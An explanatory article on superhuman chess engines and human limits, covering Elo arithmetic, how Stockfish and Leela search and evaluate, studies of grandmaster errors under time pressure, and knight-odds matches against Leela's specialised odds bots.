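# Superhuman play in chess, Go and other games, and what it shows about the limits of human thinking

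## Measuring strength, error and thinking time

A machine plays a game at a superhuman level when it is reliably stronger than the best human players under stated conditions. The conditions matter because thinking time, hardware and the starting position can each decide who wins. Chess programs became superhuman around the turn of the century (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997), and programs for Go and many other games followed. These programs are narrow AI, meaning that each handles only one task or one family of tasks.

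Board games suit the study of human limits because a person and a machine face the same position under the same rules. Chess gives researchers the most to work with because it has well over a century of recorded games, a rating for every regular tournament player, and programs strong enough to grade each move.

### Ratings

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If a player stands d points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, is

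expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.50 per game. A rating lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76 and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. The formula does not separate wins from draws, so an average score of 0.75 over four games can mean three wins and a loss or two wins and two draws.

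The same formula turned round converts a result into a rating difference. For a player who scores a fraction p of the available points,

d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a newcomer plays 20 games against opponents with an average rating of 2500 and scores 15 points. Her score as a fraction, p, is 0.75, so p/(1 − p) is 3 and the rating difference, d, is 191. Her performance rating is therefore 2691, the rating at which 15 out of 20 would have been the expected result. Javokhir Sindarov scored 10 points from 14 games at the 2026 Candidates, the tournament that picks the challenger for the world title. Defector (2026) gives his performance rating as 2908.

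The method becomes unreliable when a match is lopsided. If the newcomer had scored 19 out of 20, the formula would put her 512 points above her opponents; with 19½ it would put her 636 above, about 125 points more for an extra half-point. For 20 out of 20 the formula gives no result, because it divides by zero. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table with a slightly different curve (a score of 0.90 gives 366 points in the table and 382 by the formula), which assigns a notional 800 points to a perfect score. A perfect score is therefore evidence of a large gap but gives very little indication of its size.

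After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between actual and expected score. The constant is 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400, so when one grandmaster (a holder of the highest chess title) beats another with the same rating, the winner gains five points and the loser drops five. Until October 2025, FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, which let top players gain more points from beating much weaker opponents than the true gap would have given them. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) describes how Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning eleven games against opponents rated 2250 or lower. FIDE now uses the true difference for players rated 2650 and above.

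### The clock

A time control is the thinking time each player gets, written as minutes plus seconds added per move. FIDE assumes a 60-move game, so the total time in minutes equals the average number of seconds per move.

| Form of chess | Example | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 120 minutes | 120 seconds |
| Fast classical | 45+30 | 75 seconds |
| Rapid | 15+10 | 25 seconds |
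| Blitz | 3+2 | 5 seconds |
| Bullet | 1+0 | 1 second |

FIDE normally requires at least two hours per player for a classical game if either player is rated 2400 or higher. For 2026, however, it lets approved tournaments played at 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move count towards the classical list, so the list now mixes games with rather different thinking times.

Rapid and blitz chess have their own ratings. ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen of Norway at 2823 in classical chess, 2803 in rapid and 2860 in blitz. Each rating compares him only with people playing at the same speed, so his higher blitz rating doesn't show that he plays better moves in five seconds than in two minutes. If everyone's play got equally worse on a short clock, the ratings would stay the same. Measuring how much worse people play when they hurry requires a standard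 that doesn't depend on the players' results against each other.

### How an engine works

That judge is an engine, a program that plays a board game or evaluates its positions. In chess, it is usually Stockfish, a leading open-source engine.

An engine chooses its move by combining search with evaluation. In the search, the program tries a legal move, then a reply, then a reply to that. Each position it examines is called a node. With about 30 legal moves at every turn, two moves by each side make 810,000 lines, so the program cannot follow every line to the end of the game. It stops at some depth and applies its evaluation, a calculation that gives a position a number without looking further ahead. The number is conventionally measured in pawns, so +1.00 means White has an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn. The program then works backwards through the tree of positions, keeping the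 highest value among the continuations when White is to move and the lowest when Black is to move, until every move available now has a value.

Much of the skill in writing an engine lies in skipping lines. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. On the notebook computer used by the private tester Pohl (2026) in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, Stockfish 17 still examines about 600,000 positions a second with a single processor thread, or 72 million in the two minutes a grandmaster has for a classical move.

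Chess engines used to evaluate positions with rules that programmers wrote by hand, covering such things as king safety. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network, which learns its numerical weights from examples, and Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written rules. The developers of Stockfish 19 trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine, which learned by playing against itself. A current engine therefore has both calculation and something like learned judgement, and its lead over people could come from either.

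### Grading human moves

Suppose the engine gives White +0.50 after the best move and −0.30 after the move White played. The move lost 0.80 of a pawn, a centipawn loss of 80. Averaging this loss over a game or a career gives one number for accuracy. Researchers also count blunders (moves that lose more than a set amount) or measure the share of moves that match the engine's first choice.

All these numbers depend on how long the engine searches. A rook sacrifice can look like a blunder at a depth of ten single moves and turn out to win by force at twenty. The numbers also depend on the engine's version. The developers of Stockfish 17 estimate that it reaches roughly the analysis quality of version 14 at least six times faster, so two studies that give "Stockfish" ten seconds per move may have used engines of quite different strength.

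A harder problem is that positions differ in difficulty. Two players who trade pieces and drift towards a draw will show a tiny average loss, while a brilliant attacker in a complicated position will show a large one. In a game already won, giving back a pawn may not affect the result, but it still raises the average loss. Comparing players, or fast and slow games, is only fair if the positions were about equally hard.

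Blunder counts avoid some of this but depend on the threshold for a blunder. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a forum discussion that included Laskos, one poster argued that you can learn as little about general play from blunders as about a country's average altitude from its mountains. Another would count even a lasting weakness worth less than a pawn as a blunder. Both have a point. A study is more useful if it reports both average error and blunder counts, because the average hides rare blunders and the count leaves out everything else.

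The engine is also imperfect. Exact solutions exist only for endgames with a few pieces. Even very strong programs evaluate some positions incorrectly, and Stockfish 19 dropped a second, smaller network from earlier versions partly because it underperformed in some positions. Engine errors usually have little effect on grading humans, because humans make errors much more often. They matter most in games where the human's and the engine's choices differ by only a few centipawns.

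### Where people and engines stand now

Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) reports that Carlsen leads FIDE's classical list for December 2026 with 2804 and is the only player above 2800. Fabiano Caruana and Nakamura are both rated 2792. Gukesh Dommaraju went into his world title defence in late 2026 ranked only 26th, with a rating of 2710.

Chess engines have their own rating lists. CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, plays programs against one another, and its blitz list is based on nearly two million games (CCRL, 2026). Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, also gives the group's figures for Fischer Random and Chess324, two variants that shuffle the pieces at the start. Pohl runs another list on his own machines.

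| List | Leader | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| FIDE classical, December 2026 | Magnus Carlsen | 2804 |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 |
| Pohl, January 2026 | Stockfish (development version) | 3876 |
| Banks, Chess324, September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| Banks, Fischer Random, September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 |

Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, and its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

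Human and engine chess ratings can't be compared directly, because they come from separate pools. A rating predicts results against others in the same pool, and leading engines play almost no rated games against people. The 988-point gap between Carlsen's 2804 and the 3792 on the CCRL blitz list is therefore not a sound basis for the Elo formula's prediction that he would manage about one draw in 150 games. Each pool also has an arbitrary zero. Pohl fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and rates other engines relative to it. He holds that engine chess has had no realistic human Elo since engines became superhuman, and calls his unit "Celo" instead. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on the Fischer Random list and 3829 on the Chess324 list, but the 264-point difference doesn't show that it plays Chess324 that much worse.

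The size of a rating point is also uncertain. Pohl scores the same 120,000 games in two ways. Scoring each game separately puts first and sixteenth place 209 points apart. When he counts two games as one result, with each engine playing both sides of the same opening, the gap grows to 519. Openings also affect ratings. In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (Wolfgang and Banks, 2024), Banks explains that balanced openings produce many draws between top engines, which brings their ratings closer together.

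Several people have tried to convert engine ratings into human ones. Laskos's rule of thumb is that the FIDE rating equals 0.70 times the CCRL rating plus 840. In the same discussion, Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, recalled that he had long advised shrinking rating gaps between engines to 75 per cent of their size. He noted that Komodo was rated about 300 points above the older engine Rybka on engine lists but did only about 200 points better against people. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which runs engines on the website Lichess, finds a larger reduction, with 100 points on its scale corresponding to about 55 on Lichess. Laskos did not design his rule for CCRL blitz ratings, but applying it to Stockfish's current one gives a FIDE rating near 3490, which would mean Carlsen draws about one game in 27.

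We cannot tell from the data whether the draw rate is one in 27 or one in 150. One participant in that discussion had published two conversion tables, which converted a CCRL rating of 1500 to FIDE ratings of 2080 and 624. But engines are clearly stronger than humans. Kaufman reported that Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated near 2600, drew two and lost six of eight slow games against Rybka, despite moving first in every game. Engines have since gained hundreds of points on engine rating lists.

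Thinking time may be a better unit than rating points for measuring the gap between engines and humans. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on a four-core computer, could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of his classical thinking time, or about seven seconds for a whole game if he had two hours. They did not base this estimate on an actual match, and Stockfish has improved a great deal since.

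### Four possible sources of the human deficit

A player's errors could come from calculating too slowly to examine enough positions in the time allowed. In that case, extra time should steadily reduce the errors. Errors could also come from the limits of working memory, which holds the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. A player who loses track of a long line at the sixth move will probably lose track of it again on the second attempt, so extra time should help less, and being able to move the pieces on a board should help more.

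Stored knowledge is a third candidate. It includes memorised openings and endgames, and a feel for which plans work in which kinds of position. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may calculate quickly and accurately and still never consider the right move. The last candidate is steadiness, the ability to play at one's usual level on every move. A player who lacks it occasionally makes a large error among many good moves. Ding Liren lost the world title to Gukesh in 2024 through one careless endgame blunder in the fourteenth and last game.

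In practice, these four factors affect one another. Knowledge reduces the need for calculation, and a tired player both calculates more slowly and slips more often. At the 2026 Candidates, Nakamura thought for more than an hour against Sindarov and then made the blunder that lost the game, so the cause was not a lack of time for that move. To separate the factors, one has to change one of them, for instance by shortening the clock, and keep the others as constant as possible.

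Today's best players are products of today's training, so their distance from Stockfish is not necessarily the distance for people in general. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the psychologist Stafford reports that Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) calculated how often the moves in 125 years of professional tournament games matched Stockfish's choice. The share rises with the players' year of birth, and rises faster for those born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with a strong engine at home. Some of that faster rise may come from memorising openings from engines rather than from better thinking at the board. Larger numbers of players and better coaching could also have contributed. Still, play has improved a good deal within a few generations, with no change in the human brain to account for it. Elo ratings cannot be used to measure this improvement, since they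 only rank players against their contemporaries. Carlsen's fall from his record of 2882 to 2804, for example, does not show that his moves have become worse.

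## Grandmasters with less time to think

Slow calculation is the easiest of the four possible sources of human error to test, because shortening the clock gives players less time to calculate without changing what they know. Psychologists have argued for thirty years about how much worse this makes them play. Grandmasters should play nearly as well in a hurry if their strength comes mainly from recognising familiar patterns (a theory covered in a later section), but much worse if it comes mainly from calculating well.

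### Kasparov against whole teams

The dispute began with Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996). They studied matches in which Kasparov, then world champion, played alone against national teams of four to eight strong players, all at once. Against six opponents, he could give each game about a sixth of his time. Vidulich and Tsang's *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) put his normal rating at 2750 and his level in these matches at 2646. Gobet and Simon called the drop slight and concluded that recognition contributes much more than looking ahead to play at this level.

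By the Elo formula, a 104-point lead gives an expected score of 0.65, so Kasparov at tournament pace would beat the hurried Kasparov by about 65 to 35 over a hundred games. Some critics consider that more than a slight difference. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, pointed out that losing 100 points would have dropped him to about tenth in the world at the time of the matches, and to about 60th by the time they were writing. The philosopher Barbara Montero also thought the loss too large to support Gobet and Simon's conclusion. World rank is a poor measure of the loss, though, since it depends on how many rivals are bunched just below the leader.

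Lassiter published a critical comment on the paper in 2000, and Gobet and Simon added four more matches in their reply. With those included, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, according to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003). The interquartile range was 203.5, so the middle half of his results spanned about 200 rating points.

Short matches alone would produce much of that spread. A player who scores 4½ out of 6 performs 191 rating points above the opposition, and one who scores 5 performs 280 points above it. The extra half-point adds 89 rating points, more than the 68-point gap between 2682 and 2750. The matches are therefore consistent with a small loss, but they are too short to measure it precisely.

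Kasparov's simultaneous games also differ from blitz in a way that favours Gobet and Simon's argument, because in blitz both players hurry, whereas his opponents each had only one board to think about. Holding a level near 2680 under those conditions is impressive. But this is the record of one man, then the best player in the world, and playing six boards at a normal pace still leaves far more time per move than blitz does.

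### What blitz results can show

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied many more players. In three samples of blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, he compared the players' finishing order with their order by rating, which was based on slower games. Blitz results accounted for between 64 and 81 per cent of the variance, although the players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Burns accepted that search is important, but concluded that differences in skill depend largely on fast processes.

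A high correlation of this kind reflects how players compare with one another, so it can occur even if everyone plays much worse with less time. An invented example with five players shows this. The numbers are average centipawn losses per move, so lower is better.

| Player | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 40 |
| Ben | 15 | 45 |
| Chloe | 20 | 50 |
| David | 25 | 55 |
| Elif | 30 | 60 |

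Every player loses an extra 30 centipawns per move in blitz, so the order is the same at both speeds and blitz performance accounts for 100 per cent of the variance in slow play. But Anna plays worse in blitz than Elif does in a slow game. An engine that loses 5 centipawns per move at either speed would lead Anna by 5 in slow games and by 35 in blitz. The five players' results against one another would not show this change.

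Burns's finding rules out the possibility that some people are good at chess because they calculate deeply and others because they see things quickly. If that were so, players' rankings would change a lot in five-minute games, and they mostly don't. But the same people may be good at both. Players can also do some calculation in five seconds, and those who calculate well in three minutes probably calculate well in five seconds too.

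Van Harreveld and colleagues found that differences in skill predicted the results of chess games less well as the time controls became tighter. They found this in games on an online chess server and, in a second study, in games from world championship matches.

This is compatible with Burns's high correlation. If a 200-point lead is worth a score of 0.76 in slow chess but only 0.70 in blitz, the stronger player still finishes ahead in a long tournament, so the ranking hardly changes, but the advantage is only what a 147-point lead would normally give. Burns expected some narrowing and found it.

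The two studies disagree about the best players. Burns found that the gap between players narrowed less among stronger players, which is what we would expect if they depend less on search. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Game results may not be able to settle this, because anything that adds randomness, including a loss on time or a slip of the mouse, will narrow the gap whether or not the players' calculation suffers.

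### Counting grandmasters' blunders

Engine analysis avoids the problem by grading each move separately. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, pattern recognition, and forward search*, used it on games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where top grandmasters played both rapid and blindfold chess. Blindfold players have to remember the position because they cannot see it. Chabris and Hearst compared these games with classical games between the same players, and generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. Gobet reports their results.

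| Condition | Blunders per 1,000 moves | One blunder in |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 | 199 moves |
| Rapid | 6.85 | 146 moves |
| Rapid, blindfold | 7.63 | 131 moves |

In 40-move games, that is one blunder per player every five classical games and every three or four rapid games. The rapid blunders were also larger, by about half a pawn. The pattern held when Chabris and Hearst counted only errors of more than 3, 6 or 9 pawns. They called the decline definite and substantial, and took it as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search.

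Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had about three minutes per move in the classical games and under 30 seconds in the rapid ones, but this sixfold cut in time raised the number of blunders by only 36.5 per cent. He argued that if search were the key to strength, and if the number of positions a player examines is proportional to the time available, blunders should have increased more. Recognition makes a player's search very selective, so losing some of that search should harm play less.

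The size of the cut in thinking time is somewhat uncertain. Vidulich and Tsang put the rapid pace at about a minute per move, which would be a threefold cut. But they also say these games lasted 15 minutes, or about 22 seconds per move over 40 moves, so Gobet's figure is probably closer.

A more serious weakness is his assumption about how much a searcher would lose. The number of lines grows exponentially with depth. A program that follows all 30 legal moves at every turn needs 30 times as long to see one ply (one player's move) further ahead, so cutting its time by a factor of six costs it log 6 / log 30, or about half a ply. Even a player who did nothing but search could therefore lose rather little. A selective player who considers only two moves at each turn may lose more, because the same cut reduces depth by log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6 plies. These figures don't measure how much worse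 the chosen moves become, but a 36.5 per cent increase in blunders doesn't clearly favour either theory. Gobet conceded part of this when he wrote that, without quantitative predictions or the blunder rates of weaker players, nobody can say whether the increase is substantial.

He also objected that a threshold of 1.5 pawns picks up gross tactical mistakes, while top players more often lose to each other through small errors that add up. He added that the significance test treated every move as independent, although one blunder can make another more likely and a few players may have made most of the blunders.

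In the blindfold games, the error rate was 7.63, compared with 6.85 when players could see the board, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Keeping the current position in working memory is apparently not much of a burden for players this strong. Memory may still limit them, because even a player who can see the board has to hold in mind the position six moves ahead when calculating. Chabris and Hearst noted, and Gobet agreed, that people may play more cautiously when blindfolded. Cautious play leads to simpler positions, which would hide some of the effect of not seeing the board.

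### Twenty grandmasters at two speeds

Vidulich and Tsang's study answers the complaint about small errors because it counted errors of any size. In 1998 and 1999, the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands included a blitz event alongside the main one. Twenty grandmasters played in both events in at least one of those years. Their average rating was 2671, and Kasparov was among them in 1999. Players had about three minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games. Vidulich and Tsang kept 104 pairs of games, each with the same two opponents at both speeds, and used the engine Fritz 9 to grade every move outside the known openings.

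| | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graded moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Average loss per move, winners | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average loss per move, losers | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Eighteen of the twenty grandmasters played worse in blitz. The average grandmaster gave away about as much per move in a blitz game as a grandmaster who was losing a slow game. Errors were about a third more frequent and 50% larger. One plausible reason is that players had less time to check whether the move they liked could be refuted.

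The time per move fell by a factor of 24, or about 4.6 halvings, so the average loss rose by roughly 15 per cent with each halving. Blunders at Monaco rose by about 13 per cent per halving, if Gobet's sixfold figure is right. The two studies measured different things, and the similar rates may be a coincidence, but neither study suggests that a grandmaster's play collapses at these speeds.

The results in the table show that grandmasters do something useful with three minutes that they can't do in 7.5 seconds, which counts against the strong claim that experts barely need the time. Vidulich and Tsang go further and conclude that the results are inconsistent with intuition being the primary basis of expertise, but the results don't show how much of the quality that remains in fast play comes from recognition. To estimate that, one would want the same measurements for players of several strengths,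 to compare the effect of having less time with the effect of knowing less.

Fritz 9 is an old program and will have marked some good moves as errors. Since it graded both kinds of game, this should affect the total number of errors more than the difference between the two kinds.

The extra 0.18 of a pawn that grandmasters lose per move in blitz matters for the gap between people and machines, whatever its psychological cause. A short clock weakens an engine much less. Even on the notebook computer mentioned earlier, Stockfish examines about 4.5 million positions in 7.5 seconds. Most of what grandmasters lose in blitz therefore probably widens the gap, which the odds games in the next section measure by results.

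### Why slower moves are often worse

Within a single game, extra thought seems to have the opposite effect. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter studied more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional games at classical, rapid and blitz speeds. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory, and checked whether each later move was the engine's top move. The longer a player spent on a move, the less likely it was to match the engine's.

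In classical games, each extra minute of thought was associated with a drop of 1.8 percentage points in the chance of finding the engine's move, after controlling for the position's difficulty for the engine and the gap between the best and second-best moves. In blitz, the drop was about 0.9 points for each extra second. When the researchers sorted each format's moves into ten groups from fastest to slowest, the decline was close to a straight line and looked much the same in all three formats. Obvious recaptures, which take a second and are nearly always right, therefore can't fully explain the decline.

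Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, had already found the same pattern in three-minute online games, where players blundered more often on moves that took them longer. They studied endgame positions with few pieces, for which exact solutions exist, so they didn't have to rely on an engine's evaluations.

In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, a 2022 version of the work limited to classical games, Sunde and colleagues explained how slower moves can be worse on average even if every second of thought helps. A player who sees the answer clearly stops and moves, while one who doesn't keeps thinking. The slow moves are then mostly the ones the player found hard, and the extra time makes up only part of the difference. Accounting for difficulty as the engine measures it doesn't remove the problem,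 because a position that is simple for a program can baffle a particular grandmaster.

Sunde and colleagues compared moves that took equally long and found that players in a classical game were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to choose the best move when they had ten extra minutes left. The comparison held the move number constant, so tiredness late in the game is an unlikely cause. They suggest stress or mental load instead. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, also found that players rated 2500 or higher played worse with less time remaining. These are associations, and a player may be short of time at move 30 because the game has been difficult.

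### Whether players spend their time well

An engine on a short clock can divide its time by a fixed rule, but a person has to sense which positions deserve thought before analyzing them. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used 12.5 million games from Lichess to test how well people do this.

For each position, they compared the move Stockfish picks after looking one move ahead with the best move it finds when searching to a depth of about fifteen. The benefit of thinking is the difference between the two moves in the chance of winning, as judged by the deeper search. In one of their examples, the shallow search has Black take a pawn with the queen. The deeper search shows that this lets White sacrifice a rook and force mate, and that Black should offer to trade queens instead. Thinking has a large benefit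 in such a position, and none when both searches pick the same move.

Players thought longer where the benefit of doing so was greater, at all eleven time controls. As the benefit increased from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about two-thirds of a second in one-minute games and by nearly seven seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted more. Players also slowed down in some positions where the deeper search confirmed the first choice but the evaluations of several moves could easily have changed. This is sensible, because a player can't know in advance that calculating further won't change their choice.

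However, the time players spent on a move correlated only weakly with the benefit of thinking about it, at about 0.1 to 0.2 within a game, so even the better players on the site must often have spent time on positions that didn't need it. The correlation is probably low partly because a shallow engine search is a crude stand-in for a person's first impression.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, kept difficulty constant by comparing moves made in the same position. They picked two middlegame positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. Deeper search raises the chance of winning by about 0.15 in one position and makes no difference in the other. Players with longer time controls chose better moves only in the position where deeper search helps, and the improvement levelled off after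 an initial rise. Weaker players gained the most, while stronger players chose good moves even at the fastest time control and improved somewhat with more time.

This is fairly good evidence that more time helps when a position requires calculation. It also shows why averages over whole games can make the effect look small, since many moves need little thought and players make them just as well on a short clock. But the evidence comes from only two positions, and the players chose their own time controls, so those in the ten-minute games may have differed from those in the one-minute games in ways other than thinking time.

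Strong players also keep calculating in very fast games. In a study of blitz by Chang and Lane, which Vidulich and Tsang review, both weaker and stronger players spent considerable time on selected moves, and the stronger group did so more. The stronger players' blunders tended to involve deeper calculation. Blitz therefore tests calculation as well as recognition, contrary to what some early arguments assumed. Players have time for only a little calculation, and part of the skill is choosing when to do it.

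### When the clock runs down

Players' moves are least accurate when they have almost run out of time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, graded about 329,000 positions from online bullet, blitz and rapid games. Players lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half of their starting time left, and 136 when they had less than 5 per cent left. They took about 1.2 seconds per move in that last stretch, compared with 4.5 seconds earlier.

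These players were not grandmasters and had online ratings from 1200 to 2500, and even the figure of 60 comes from fast games. The twenty grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee lost 38 centipawns per move in blitz. The two studies used different engines and selected moves differently, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a hurried expert still has a great deal of knowledge to draw on.

Positions in time trouble may also be harder than others, or simply different. Anderson and colleagues noticed that a weak player under extreme time pressure can have a low blunder rate just because the position offers few ways to go wrong. Dziwniel and Lu could separate the effect of time from that of the position because they had trained a neural network to predict the moves people actually play, including mistakes, from the position, the players' ratings and the time on both clocks. They could give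 the network the same position twice and change only the time.

This test used 183,426 positions in which the human player was short of time. Where less than 5 per cent of the starting time remained, people blundered in 11.6 per cent of positions, and the network blundered in 11.4 per cent when given the true clock times. Changing the clock inputs to show ample time lowered the network's blunder rate to 9.0 per cent. On that estimate, lack of time caused only about a fifth of the blunders. The effect was larger on a broader sample of positions, where the rate rose from 5.2 per cent on a full clock to 8.8 per cent when 2 per cent of the time remained.

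Dziwniel and Lu caution that their results describe models fitted to human games, not human behaviour itself. The network's training data would rarely have included a typical time-scramble position paired with a full clock, so its predictions for that case are partly guesswork. If they are even roughly right, players would have made most of their time-scramble blunders even with plenty of time left, because they misjudged the position or overlooked something that a longer look wouldn't have revealed.

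## Grandmasters against an engine that starts without a piece

Ordinary games show little about how much stronger a current engine is than a grandmaster, because the engine wins nearly all of them and the Elo formula is unreliable for such lopsided scores. In odds games, the engine starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen, which makes the scores closer. The head start a grandmaster needs to score half the points then gives a measure of the gap.

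Odds games also help measure how much worse people play in a hurry. The versions of Leela in these matches spend only a second or two on each move, however long the human has, so a person's results in fast and slow games can be compared against a nearly fixed opponent.

Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that opened a bot that starts without a knight to challengers on Lichess in November 2023 (Lc0, 2023). By December 2025, the project's five odds bots had played a million games there, about 700,000 of them without a queen. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who recalled Rybka's games against Benjamin, runs the bots on his home computers, tunes their settings and writes many of the match reports.

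### Choosing moves that people answer badly

An ordinary engine handles odds games poorly because it chooses moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. When it starts without a knight, it evaluates every line as lost and picks the one that loses least. Uri Blass gave an old example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, a discussion that Kaufman began in 2024. The early program Kaissa, when in check, gave away a rook because moving its king would have allowed a forced mate. But the mate required a hard-to-see sacrifice, and Kaufman replied that even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas giving up the rook was like resigning. He argued that when two moves both lose against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result in practice.

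A Lichess article, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option a third of the time can't be exploited. But against someone who picks rock too often, always choosing paper wins more, although an alert opponent could punish it.

The first odds bots relied on a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that this worked less well the more pieces Leela was missing. When the ordinary network played without its bishops, it seemed to evaluate some positions as though it still had them. In late 2024 the team switched to networks trained for odds games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another contributor describe the training. A version of Leela plays 100,000 to 500,000 games, a piece down, against networks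 that imitate human play. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns strong play for one side and human play, including mistakes, for the other.

Leela's search also needed changing. It adds positions to a tree one at a time and spends most of its visits on the moves that have done best so far, for both sides. The longer it runs, the more reliably it finds the opponent's best defence, and the lower it rates a trap. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) proposed letting the search learn about the opponent's replies only up to a set number of visits. After that, it keeps sampling those replies in the proportions it had reached by then, even if one turns out to be a mistake.

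Suppose Leela is considering a trap, and the first few visits to the opponent's replies divide 80 to 20 between a natural capture and a quiet refutation. Leela's chance of winning is 90 per cent after the capture and 5 per cent after the refutation. An ordinary search soon gives nearly all its visits to the refutation and values the trap at about 5 per cent. If the proportions are frozen, the trap's value is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5, or 73 per cent, and Leela plays it.

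Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, wins | Search-contempt, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, searching more positions made the ordinary version play worse, so the team had capped it at about 800 positions per move for queen odds and 20,000 for knight odds. The new search showed no such limit in this test. Joshi estimates that it adds about 150 Elo points against people online. The bots adopted it in February 2025, so they are stronger now than in earlier matches.

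### Knight odds at several speeds

One stated aim of Lc0's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) was to find out how much time a strong grandmaster needs to have even chances. Navara, rated 2688, beat Leela's Contempt version 7–3 in March 2024. Later results have depended heavily on the time control.

| Player | Date | Time control | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | 3+2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
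| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | 15+10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 17% |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Slower than 3+2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | 3+2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 20% |
| Joel Benjamin | To January 2025 | 10+3 | 1 | 14 | 62 | 10% |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60+30 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 56% |

Lenderman's games were the first good test of a specialised network. Marcogio9 (2024) calls the match unofficial in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* and notes that Komodo Dragon had the best previous engine record at knight odds, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters.

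Liang had almost the same rating as Navara. Under the rules in Lc0's *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (2024), the match began at 10+5, the players could change the speed after each pair of games, and the first to win six games won the match. Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang finished with one win, seven draws and six losses, and that all six losses and four of the draws came at 3+2. He therefore won one and drew three of the four slower games.

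By the Elo formula, Liang performed 89 points above Leela in the slower games and 241 below it at 3+2, a difference of 330. He played only four slower games, far too few for this number to be reliable. If he had lost one of his three draws in them, the difference would have been about 240. The comparison with Navara's match is a little firmer, because both men played at 3+2. Navara scored 75 per cent and Liang 20 per cent, which suggests that the new network gained several hundred points, though Navara had also prepared unusually well.

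Benjamin's games give the better comparison of fast and slow play. He had won only one of 77 practice games at ten minutes plus three seconds per move, according to Kaufman's posts before the match in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024). With an hour plus 30 seconds per move, he won the match 4½–3½, as Kaufman reported in a 2025 continuation of the thread with Blass. Benjamin was 60 years old and rated 2473.

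Benjamin's results put him 374 points below Leela in the practice games and 44 above it in the match, a gain of 418 points with about seven times as much thinking time. Some of the gain may reflect the greater effort people make in a serious match. Leela's settings also changed during the match. After Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third, the team let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and he then lost one game and drew four. Kaufman conceded that the timing could be a coincidence.

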